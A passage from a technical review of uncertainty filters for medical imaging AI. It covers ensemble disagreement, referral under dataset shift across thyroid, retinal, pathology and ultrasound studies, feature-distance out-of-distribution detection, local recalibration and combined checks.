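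Plain confidence can be computed from one network, so the five-network ensemble could also be compared with its members used singly. The ensemble's AUROC was 0.938, compared with an average of 0.935 for single members, and its AURC was 0.0310, compared with 0.0324. It gave "no biopsy" to 0.14% of cancers instead of 0.26%. It sent 32.3% of images to radiologists instead of 33.3%, a difference that could be chance. These gains are small, and the ensemble requires five times the training. All five members started from the same network, already trained on everyday photographs, which may have limited how much they differed.

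Both comparisons used only TN5000. On TN3K the researchers applied only the settings based on mutual information, so the study can't show whether settings based on plain confidence would have transferred better. It also doesn't show whether the other four networks help more on unfamiliar images, which is the main reason for training them.

### Limits of the thyroid test

TN5000 has no patient identifiers, so the researchers split it by image. They found no duplicates or near-duplicates, but different images of the same patient could still be in both the training and test sets. That overlap would inflate the TN5000 results and exaggerate the drop on TN3K.

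The two collections also differ in how the images were cropped. The networks see only a crop around the nodule, which the researchers made from rectangular boxes for TN5000 and from detailed outlines for TN3K. They could not separate the effect of cropping from that of new patients and machines. If cropping caused much of the loss, a hospital could avoid that part of it by preparing images the original way.

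The researchers trained the ensemble they tested on TN3K after the five rounds of internal testing, so the internal and TN3K results do not describe exactly the same networks. Results from only one outside dataset also cannot show whether a fall of this size is typical.

### US-trained networks on Indian retinal photographs

An older test shows that a filter can fail even when the networks seem to work well on images from a new source. In the 2022 RETINA benchmark, Band and colleagues trained networks on 35,126 retinal photographs from a US collection to detect diabetic eye disease serious enough to threaten sight. They tested the networks on 42,670 more US photographs and on 2,929 from India, which were taken with different equipment and had more visual defects.

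The study ranked the images in each test set by the entropy of the average prediction and referred the most uncertain 50% or 70% to a specialist, instead of applying a fixed threshold. Because the share of referred images was set in advance, the test shows whether the ranking still worked after the move, but not how many Indian photographs a threshold set on US data would have excluded.

The table compares ordinary networks with Monte Carlo dropout and variational networks. Variational networks learn a range of values for each weight and draw new values from it for each run. Every ensemble has three members.

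| Accuracy | US, none referred | US, 50% | US, 70% | India, none referred | India, 50% | India, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 88.6% | 95.9% | 96.5% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 85.4% |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3% | 97.2% | 97.9% | 87.5% | 92.4% | 90.1% |
| One dropout network | 90.9% | 97.4% | 98.1% | 86.8% | 88.1% | 88.2% |
| Dropout ensemble | 91.6% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 87.6% | 88.0% | 87.7% |
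| One variational network | 85.7% | 94.5% | 95.9% | 84.1% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Variational ensemble | 87.8% | 95.4% | 96.7% | 87.0% | 93.7% | 94.0% |

Without referral, the deep ensemble's accuracy was only about 3 points lower in India. Its AUROC was higher there (0.942 compared with 0.903), and its calibration error rose only from 0.06 to 0.08. A hospital that checked only these figures would probably conclude the system was ready to use.

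Referral worked much less well in India than in the US. Referring 70% of photographs cut the deep ensemble's error rate from 9.7% to 2.1% in the US, but only from 12.5% to 9.9% in India.

A stricter threshold gave lower accuracy, with worse results when 70% of the Indian photographs were referred than when 50% were. These figures imply an error rate of about 10% on the 30% of photographs with the most confident answers and about 4% on the next 20%. Both rates are rough because the accuracies have standard errors of around one point. But a hospital that responded to errors by tightening the threshold could have kept a less accurate group of answers.

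Performance in the US poorly predicted which method would work best in India. The dropout ensemble performed best in the US at every referral rate, but referring 70% of the Indian photographs barely improved its performance. The variational ensemble was the least accurate of these three ensembles in the US and the most accurate in India after referral.

A threshold fixed on US photographs might have failed on Indian ones without any warning. Band and colleagues measured how often an Indian photograph received a higher entropy than a US one. For the deep ensemble the AUROC was 0.417, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the ensemble tended to be less uncertain about the Indian photographs. The fixed threshold would therefore probably have accepted at least as large a share of the Indian photographs as of the US ones, with more errors among the accepted answers. The researchers did not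 test this.

The Indian collection also had a different mix of mild and severe disease. Resampling it to match the US mix improved referral only slightly, which suggests that the problem came mainly from differences in equipment or patients.

The same kind of filter worked much better when only the severity of the disease changed. In a separate experiment, the researchers excluded severe cases from the training data and then tested on severe cases from the US collection. The deep ensemble recognised 74.5% of them with no referral, 89.8% with half referred and 97.0% with 70% referred.

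### Tissue slides from unseen scanners

Pathology offers a cleaner test of a new scanner. Wang and colleagues used Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node slides from five Dutch medical centres. Their method works with the range between the networks' lowest and highest probabilities that a tile, a small square of a slide, contains tumour. They trained the networks on 383,406 tiles from three centres with 3DHistech scanners and tested them on 255,968 tiles from two centres with Philips and Hamamatsu scanners.

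They compared a deep ensemble of five networks with two methods that prepare for such changes during training. In CreDRO, their own method, each member trains for a different amount of change. One member learns only from the half of each batch where its errors are largest, another learns from the whole batch, and the other three use shares in between. The difficult images may belong to groups that are rare in the training data but common elsewhere, so the members should disagree more where such groups appear. In CreDE, an earlier method, each network produces a lower and an upper probability, and all members prepare for the same amount of change.

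The researchers then rejected the most uncertain tiles first and measured accuracy on the rest. CreDRO had the highest accuracy averaged over all rejection rates, ahead of the deep ensemble. With CreDE, accuracy fell as they rejected more tiles, so it did worse than rejecting tiles at random.

Like AURC, this average also rewards networks that are more accurate to begin with. The researchers therefore also calculated the share of the possible improvement that each filter achieved:

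(A(*r*) − A(0)) / (1 − A(0))

Here A(*r*) is the accuracy on the remaining tiles after refusing a share *r*, and A(0) is the accuracy with no refusals. CreDRO also did well on this measure, so its lead came partly from ranking errors better.

CreDE's failure shows that a method designed for new hospitals can still give misleading scores there. The evidence for CreDRO is also narrower than the number of tiles suggests, because the tiles come from only 50 slides, and those from the same slide share a patient, a stain and a scanner. Like the retinal benchmark, the study ranked images within the test set, so it does not show how many tiles a fixed threshold would have accepted.

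### Resetting the threshold with local scans

A new threshold can be enough if the scores still rank cases well after the move. In the London breast-screening test, the AI still ranked cancers well, so a new threshold could remove most of the unnecessary flags. The thyroid networks' AUROC fell to 0.787, and a new threshold cannot raise it. It can only trade coverage for accuracy, with lower accuracy at a given coverage than before the move.

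A hospital with TN3K's images but no labels could have loosened the threshold until half of the images passed. But it would then have accepted many images that the original threshold excluded, without knowing how often the networks were wrong on them.

A hospital can correct the probabilities using labelled scans, and may need only a few. *MedJev* (2026) describes a system that predicts outcomes such as death in hospital. An adjustment fitted on 50 local examples cut its calibration error from 0.286 to about 0.03. With 200 examples, the error was between 0.014 and 0.064 across several tasks. The AUROC did not change, because the adjustment keeps patients in the same order of risk. A similar adjustment might therefore correct much of the thyroid system's calibration error of 0.190, but not its weaker separation of cancers from benign nodules. However, the *MedJev* system does not read scans,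 and Sadib and colleagues did not try recalibration on TN3K.

A hospital needs more labels to check the accepted answers. Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound requires 59 accepted cases without an error to certify an accuracy of 95%. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) uses an approximation that requires 52. The approximation's lower bound on accuracy is *m* / (*m* + *z*²) for *m* accepted cases without an error, with *z* = 1.645 for 95% confidence.

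Those are accepted cases, so a filter that refuses more scans after a move requires more labelled images to check. At the strict thyroid setting, the system answered for 100 of 614 images, so a hospital would need to label about 360 images to obtain 59 accepted ones. Detecting a serious failure takes far fewer. If 22% of accepted answers are wrong, as at that setting, the chance of seeing no errors among 20 accepted answers is less than 1%, and obtaining those 20 would require labelling about 120 images.

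The number of labels required differs widely between studies. *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation* (2026) reset thresholds at a new site for outlines of 12 organs. These thresholds decide which points in a scan belong to an organ, rather than which scans to exclude, and the aim was to miss no more than 10% of the organ. With 25 local cases, one formula for bounding the missed fraction gave a meaningful threshold for six organs, and another for only two. The choice of formula can therefore matter as much as having more scans. The study covers one network and one pair of sites, and it does not compare resetting the threshold with retraining.

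*Adapt or Calibrate?* tested systems that answer questions about medical images. It found that 250 local labels were too few to certify the models as a group, although some models with strong confidence scores could pass individually. With about 1,000 labels on one collection, or 2,500 on two others, it worked best to use half the labels to improve the confidence score and half to certify the threshold.

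Local data can also help in choosing training settings. Band and colleagues chose settings using 733 labelled Indian photographs together with US ones, then retrained the networks. The table gives accuracy on the remaining Indian photographs, averaged over all referral rates.

| Ensemble | Settings chosen with US data only | Settings chosen with US and Indian data |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 91.0% | 90.7% |
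| Dropout | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Variational | 92.4% | 93.7% |

The extra data slightly improved the dropout and variational ensembles but did not improve the deep ensemble. The networks were never trained on the Indian photographs, so retraining on local data could still produce a larger gain.

None of these three imaging studies froze a consensus filter, reset its threshold using scans from a new site, and tested it on other scans from that site. *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions* (2026) describes a suitable design for a different kind of system, one that sorts slides of breast tissue. The researchers first apply the original threshold to a hospital's slides. They then choose a new threshold using a few of those slides, aiming to catch 90% of abnormal cases, and test it on the rest. Repeating this with 200 random selections shows how much the result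 depends on which slides the hospital labels.

*Adapt or Calibrate?* points out that even after a successful reset, the site has to label and certify again if its scanner or patients change.

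## Whether disagreement detects unfamiliar scans or only hard ones

A consensus score measures how strongly the members support a diagnosis, not how closely a scan resembles the training data. One objection to these filters is therefore that they exclude the wrong scans. They exclude a scan from the usual scanner if it shows faint signs of disease and the members' probabilities are close to 0.5, but accept a scan from an unfamiliar scanner if the members happen to agree. The retinal photographs from India fit this objection, because the US-trained deep ensemble tended to be less uncertain about them than about US photographs.

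The usual reply is that a clinic needs a filter to remove wrong answers, wherever the scans come from. A wrong diagnosis harms the patient as much on a familiar scan as on an unfamiliar one, and refusing an unfamiliar scan that the networks read correctly only adds to the radiologists' work. The Indian photographs partly support this view. Referring the most uncertain half of them still lowered the deep ensemble's error rate, although its uncertainty did not distinguish them as unfamiliar.

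### When removing unfamiliar scans removes errors

Suppose a detector refuses every unfamiliar scan and accepts every familiar one, and the networks are wrong on 10% of familiar scans. The table shows how the detector performs in four situations.

| Share of scans that are unfamiliar | Error rate on unfamiliar scans | Error rate without the detector | Coverage with the detector | Error rate with the detector |
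|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 10% | 95% | 10% |
| 5% | 50% | 12% | 95% | 10% |
| 60% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| 60% | 50% | 34% | 40% | 10% |

When unfamiliar scans are rare, even a perfect detector of them hardly reduces errors, because most errors occur on familiar scans. A filter for doubtful diagnoses is more useful in that case. After a hospital replaces its scanners, the detector removes 30 of every 34 errors if the networks perform badly on the new images, but if they perform well, it excludes 60% of the scans without improving accuracy.

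Some unfamiliar scans have no right answer. *A knee cannot have lung disease* (Wollek, Willem and colleagues, 2022) describes how a labelling mistake could send a knee X-ray to a network that detects lung disease. Any finding from the network would be meaningless, so a filter has to detect that the image does not belong there.

A network can also be right about an unfamiliar scan by chance. Suppose the networks do no better than guessing on 100 scans from an unknown scanner and get 50 right. If a filter is tested only on the errors it lets through, accepting those 50 counts as a success, but a hospital can't pick them out before it knows the diagnoses. The hospital should decide by the error rate it can expect on scans of this kind, and at 50% it should refuse all 100. If the networks were right on 95 because the disease looks much the same as it does on familiar scanners, the hospital should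 accept all 100. The best argument for checking familiarity separately is that nobody knows which situation applies until someone labels some of the new scans.

### Two benchmarks of error detection

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared nine methods for detecting a network's errors on mostly familiar images. The six image collections included chest X-rays, breast ultrasound, retinal photographs and slices of abdominal CT. The study did not deliberately introduce new scanners or hospitals, although the training and test images of bowel tissue came from different centres.

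Ensembles of three networks classified images slightly better than single networks on all six collections. On the CT slices, accuracy rose from 90.2% to 92.1%. But the ensemble's average probability for its chosen answer did not consistently separate errors from correct answers better than a single network's probability did. The researchers measured this separation with AUROC so that making fewer errors would not in itself raise an ensemble's score. They concluded that a method's success at recognising unfamiliar inputs does not predict its success at finding errors on familiar ones.

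Bernhardt and colleagues scored their ensembles by average probability and did not test disagreement. Sadib and colleagues tested it in their thyroid study, where plain confidence did better than mutual information, a measure of disagreement, on both AUGRC (0.023 compared with 0.030) and AURC.

In 2023, Bungert and colleagues added changes that the earlier benchmark lacked, including corrupted images, new sites and unseen forms of disease. They did not test ensembles. Monte Carlo dropout performed best overall, but only by a small margin.

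| Test images | AURC, confidence of one network | AURC, Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, familiar | 0.153 | 0.149 |
| Chest X-rays, other collections | 0.231 | 0.221 |
| Skin lesions, familiar | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Skin lesions, unseen types | 0.493 | 0.493 |

No score reliably prevented silent failures. One score did better than all the others on skin images from one new hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, but did poorly on images from another, Hospital Clínic in Barcelona.

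Ensembles have done better in later tests on outlines, although the 2024 segmentation benchmark also found that different methods work better for recognising new sources than for finding poor outlines.

### Networks trained to recognise the scanner

*Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (Wong, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) compared the detection of unfamiliar images with the detection of classification errors in fetal ultrasound. The clinical task was to identify whether an image showed the abdomen, brain, femur or thorax. The researchers also trained networks on the same 8,963 images to identify the scanner model (one of three), the type of image or the mother's weight group. They combined these four tasks with eight uncertainty methods and five random seeds, giving 160 networks.

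They then tested the networks on images from two other sources, one with similar scanners and one in Africa with less advanced scanners. With almost every uncertainty method, the networks trained to recognise scanners were best at distinguishing these images from familiar ones. The researchers suggest that this training makes a network sensitive to texture and noise. When the unfamiliar images instead came from the original source but showed other parts of the body, the networks trained on anatomy did best by a wide margin.

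Next, the researchers used each network's uncertainty to decide which anatomical answers to withhold. On images from both outside sources, the scanner-trained networks now generally had lower accuracy, averaged over all levels of coverage, than the anatomy-trained ones. This is probably because the anatomy networks still gave correct answers for many outside images, so rejecting those images removed correct answers.

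The study is only indirect evidence about separately trained networks, because its "ensemble" was one network with several heads, which are output layers that start from different random weights. The heads share the rest of the network, so they have less room to disagree than separately trained networks do.

### Measuring distance from the training scans

The main alternative to comparing answers is to measure how far a scan lies from the training scans in feature space. Each scan is a point in this space, with the network's internal features as its coordinates. The method needs only one network:

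1. Run the training scans through the trained network and save their features from a chosen layer.
2. Shorten each list of features, for example by averaging neighbouring values or by keeping the few combinations that vary most (principal component analysis).
3. Process a new scan in the same way.
4. Calculate its distance from the training scans, and refuse it if the distance is above a threshold.

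One option is the Mahalanobis distance, which Leming and Im used in their Alzheimer's follow-up. If the features are uncorrelated, its square is

D² = Σ ((*x*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ) / *σ*ᵢ)²

Here *x*ᵢ is the new scan's value for feature *i*, and *μ*ᵢ and *σ*ᵢ are that feature's average and standard deviation in the training set. Suppose two features have standard deviations of 10 and 1. A scan that differs from the average only by 10 on the first feature has a D² of 1, while a scan that differs only by 5 on the second has a D² of 25. A large difference in a feature that normally varies a lot therefore adds little to D².

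Nearest-neighbour distance is the ordinary distance from the new scan to its *k*-th closest training scan. It works better than Mahalanobis distance when the training scans form separate groups. If half of them come from one hospital and half from another, a new scan midway between the two groups could lie exactly at the overall average. Its Mahalanobis distance would then be 0 even though it resembles none of the training scans, while its nearest-neighbour distance would be large. However, a hospital using nearest-neighbour distance has to store features from every training scan, which raises privacy questions.

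*Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Woodland, Patel and colleagues, 2024) showed how much step 2 matters for finding poor outlines of the liver on MRI. With all of one network's features, the Mahalanobis calculation had an AUROC of 0.48, no better than guessing, and preparing it took about 2.6 hours and 75.5 gigabytes of storage. With the features reduced to 256 numbers, the AUROC was 0.93.

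### Distance checks on unfamiliar scans

Mahalanobis distance works well when a scan is very different from the training data. Wollek and colleagues trained a network on 78,468 chest X-rays and tested it with X-rays of hands, arms and other parts of the body. Mahalanobis distance detected these non-chest images with an average AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.726 for a score based on the network's largest raw output.

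*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 methods that engineers can add to a trained network. One of its three tests used a network that recognises Alzheimer's disease on brain MRI. The unfamiliar images included scans from a scanner model absent from training, scans of strokes and brain tumours, CT scans, and MRI of the heart and abdomen. The supplement gives the average AUROC for each kind of method.

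| What the method uses | Cells in tissue | Surgical video | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal features | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Features and outputs | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Outputs only | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

On brain MRI, methods that used only a network's outputs did little better than guessing. This supports the objection to consensus filters, which also use only outputs, but the benchmark did not test disagreement between separately trained networks. The averages also do not show how well any method recognised the new scanner.

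In *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025) used 2,232 CT scans to test a detector that learns from examples of unfamiliar scans. A network first outlines a suspected lung tumour. Software then cuts out four cubes around the outline and extracts the network's features from each. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, uses these features to classify the scan as familiar or unfamiliar. The forest can learn from as few as 20 lung cancer scans and 20 unfamiliar ones.

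The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing each kind of scan from lung cancer scans. The forests' training data included other scans of the first four kinds but none of the last two.

| Unfamiliar scans | Output confidence | Mahalanobis distance | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney cancer | 0.957 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| Healthy pancreas | 0.946 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| Blood clot in the lung | 0.886 | 0.873 | 0.958 |
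| Chest, no Covid-19 | 0.866 | 0.845 | 0.933 |
| Chest, Covid-19 | 0.894 | 0.712 | 0.947 |
| Breast cancer | 0.919 | 0.964 | 0.973 |

Mahalanobis distance was nearly perfect on scans of other parts of the body. On chest scans of patients with blood clots or Covid-19, which can resemble lung cancer, it did worse than the network's own confidence. The forest did better on both, but it missed 69% of the blood clot scans and 64% of the Covid-19 scans in which the network outlined only a small region. These figures, like the last two rows of the table, come from averaging several forests. The researchers call this an ensemble, but all the forests use features from the same segmentation network.

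The network also apparently read some of this study's unfamiliar scans correctly, outlining no lung tumour on about a third of the kidney, pancreas and Covid-negative scans. The researchers tried treating every scan with no outlined tumour as unfamiliar, which raised the averaged forests' AUROC on the Covid-negative scans from 0.928 to 0.950. The detector therefore improved partly by refusing scans on which the network had made no error. In a clinic where every patient has a confirmed lung tumour, though, a scan with no outlined tumour would deserve a check.

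### Distance checks on poor outlines

Woodland and colleagues also compared distance with disagreement between five networks. They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the networks' predictions, averaged over the scan. At MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, they counted an outline as a failure if its Dice score was below 0.95. At another hospital, Houston Methodist, the limit for the network in the table was 0.80.

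| Score | AUROC, MD Anderson (27 scans) | AUROC, Houston Methodist (352 scans) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of one network | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Disagreement of five networks | 0.96 | Not tested |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.00 | Not tested |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Output-based scores did best at MD Anderson and distances at Houston Methodist. Neither result is secure, because MD Anderson had only 27 scans and only 7 outlines at Houston Methodist counted as failures. The researchers also chose the reported setting for each distance by its result on the test scans. They did not test the ensemble at Houston Methodist, where its disagreement might have held up better than one network's confidence.

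Individual scans at MD Anderson show how the methods differ. Both distances gave unusually high scores to six scans of one patient, who had a large tumour and was missing parts of the liver. The quality of the outlines on these scans varied widely, so the high distances reflected unusual anatomy, which did not always cause an error. The ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout gave their highest scores to a scan with an imaging artefact.

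### Marks that distance overlooks

Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, found that many detection methods miss conspicuous marks if their colour differs from that of the features the network uses. They trained networks to classify skin lesions on images without ink marks or colour charts, then tested 40 detection methods on images that contained them.

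Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink, which is close to the lesions' colour, than for black ink. To check that colour was the cause, the researchers digitally recoloured the charts, and most methods still did better on the lesion-like colours. They also added small squares to chest X-rays for networks that detect an enlarged heart, which appears bright. Mahalanobis distance detected bright squares better than dark ones, but detected dark squares better when the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images.

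The cause may be that Mahalanobis distance discounts features that normally vary a lot. The researchers found that changing the colour of the marks mostly affected such features, so even a striking change added little to the distance. Removing the five feature combinations most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap for several methods.

Across the real ink marks and colour charts, the average AUROC of feature-based methods was 7.1 percentage points lower for colours unlike the lesions than for colours like them. The drop was only 1.5 points for methods based mainly on the network's output, which include deep ensembles. Despite this smaller drop, output-based methods were worse at detecting colour charts in colours unlike the lesions, with an average AUROC of about 0.60 in the published results, compared with 0.80 for feature-based methods. They were better at detecting ink in such colours,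 at about 0.71 compared with 0.63. Each figure uses the method's best setting, which favours methods with many settings to try.

Across ink colours, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance correlated only weakly with the loss of accuracy (r = 0.39), so the marks it detected best were not reliably the most harmful. Purple ink lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points and black ink by 9, so a filter that misses these colours also lets many errors through.

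### Combining distance with consensus

A system can require a scan to pass both kinds of check. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, accept an image only if

*s*_OOD ≥ *τ*_OOD and *s*_ID ≥ *τ*_ID

The score *s*_OOD measures how familiar the image is, *s*_ID measures confidence in the answer, and each has its own threshold *τ*. In a medical system, engineers could use negative feature distance for familiarity, so that a higher score means a more familiar image, and the consensus score for confidence. A knee X-ray should then fail the familiarity threshold even if every network reports lung disease, and a familiar but ambiguous scan should fail the confidence threshold.

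Some errors would still pass both checks. In skin images from Memorial Sloan Kettering, Bungert and colleagues found malignant lesions that were small, bright and round, like the benign lesions in the training set. These lesions lay deep among the benign ones in the network's feature space, and the network confidently classified some of them as benign. A distance check would probably accept such an image, and so would a consensus check if the other networks made the same mistake.

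The second check also reduces coverage. If each check passes 90% of the familiar scans that the networks read correctly, the two together pass between 80% and 90% of them, depending on how many scans both checks reject.

Li and colleagues tested the design on everyday photographs and did not test a distance check on medical scans. Two scores worked clearly better than one when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training images, but only marginally better when they were similar. Part of the gain is automatic, because one of their measures uses the best pair of thresholds for the test images, and setting one threshold low enough to accept everything is the same as using the other score alone. Two scores therefore can't do worse on this measure, but they could in a hospital that has to fix both thresholds in advance. The researchers also count every accepted unfamiliar image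 as an error, which is appropriate for a knee X-ray but not for a readable scan from a new scanner.

Engineers can instead combine the scores into one. Gogulapati combined a single network's confidence and entropy with the distance between an image's features and the average for the predicted class. To decide how much weight to give each signal, Gogulapati fitted a statistical model to 1,000 photographs, 76 of them misclassified. Adding distance made the combined score worse at detecting errors, lowering its AUROC from 0.924 to 0.881. When 1,000 images were used to set a threshold that limited the error rate to 5%, the combined score accepted 80.6% of test images, while entropy alone accepted 84.8%.

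All of Gogulapati's images were familiar, so the experiment could measure how much adding distance worsened performance on those images but not whether it helped with unfamiliar scans. It also used only one network. Setting separate thresholds for distance and confidence would avoid part of the loss, because a distance check can exclude an image without changing how the confidence score ranks the rest.

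None of these studies combined a distance check with disagreement between separately trained networks on medical scans. Engineers could build such a system with little extra work, since any network in an existing ensemble can supply the features for the distance check. They could set the distance threshold without knowing any diagnoses, for example so that 95% of familiar scans pass. However, they would need scans with known diagnoses to measure the error rate among scans that pass both checks.

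A hospital could also record distances without using them to refuse scans. Wong and colleagues recommend monitoring incoming data with a method that detects unfamiliar images, and deciding which cases to refer to a doctor with one that detects errors. If typical distances rose after the hospital replaced a scanner, staff could label some of the new scans to check the networks' accuracy, while still using the consensus score to decide individual cases.
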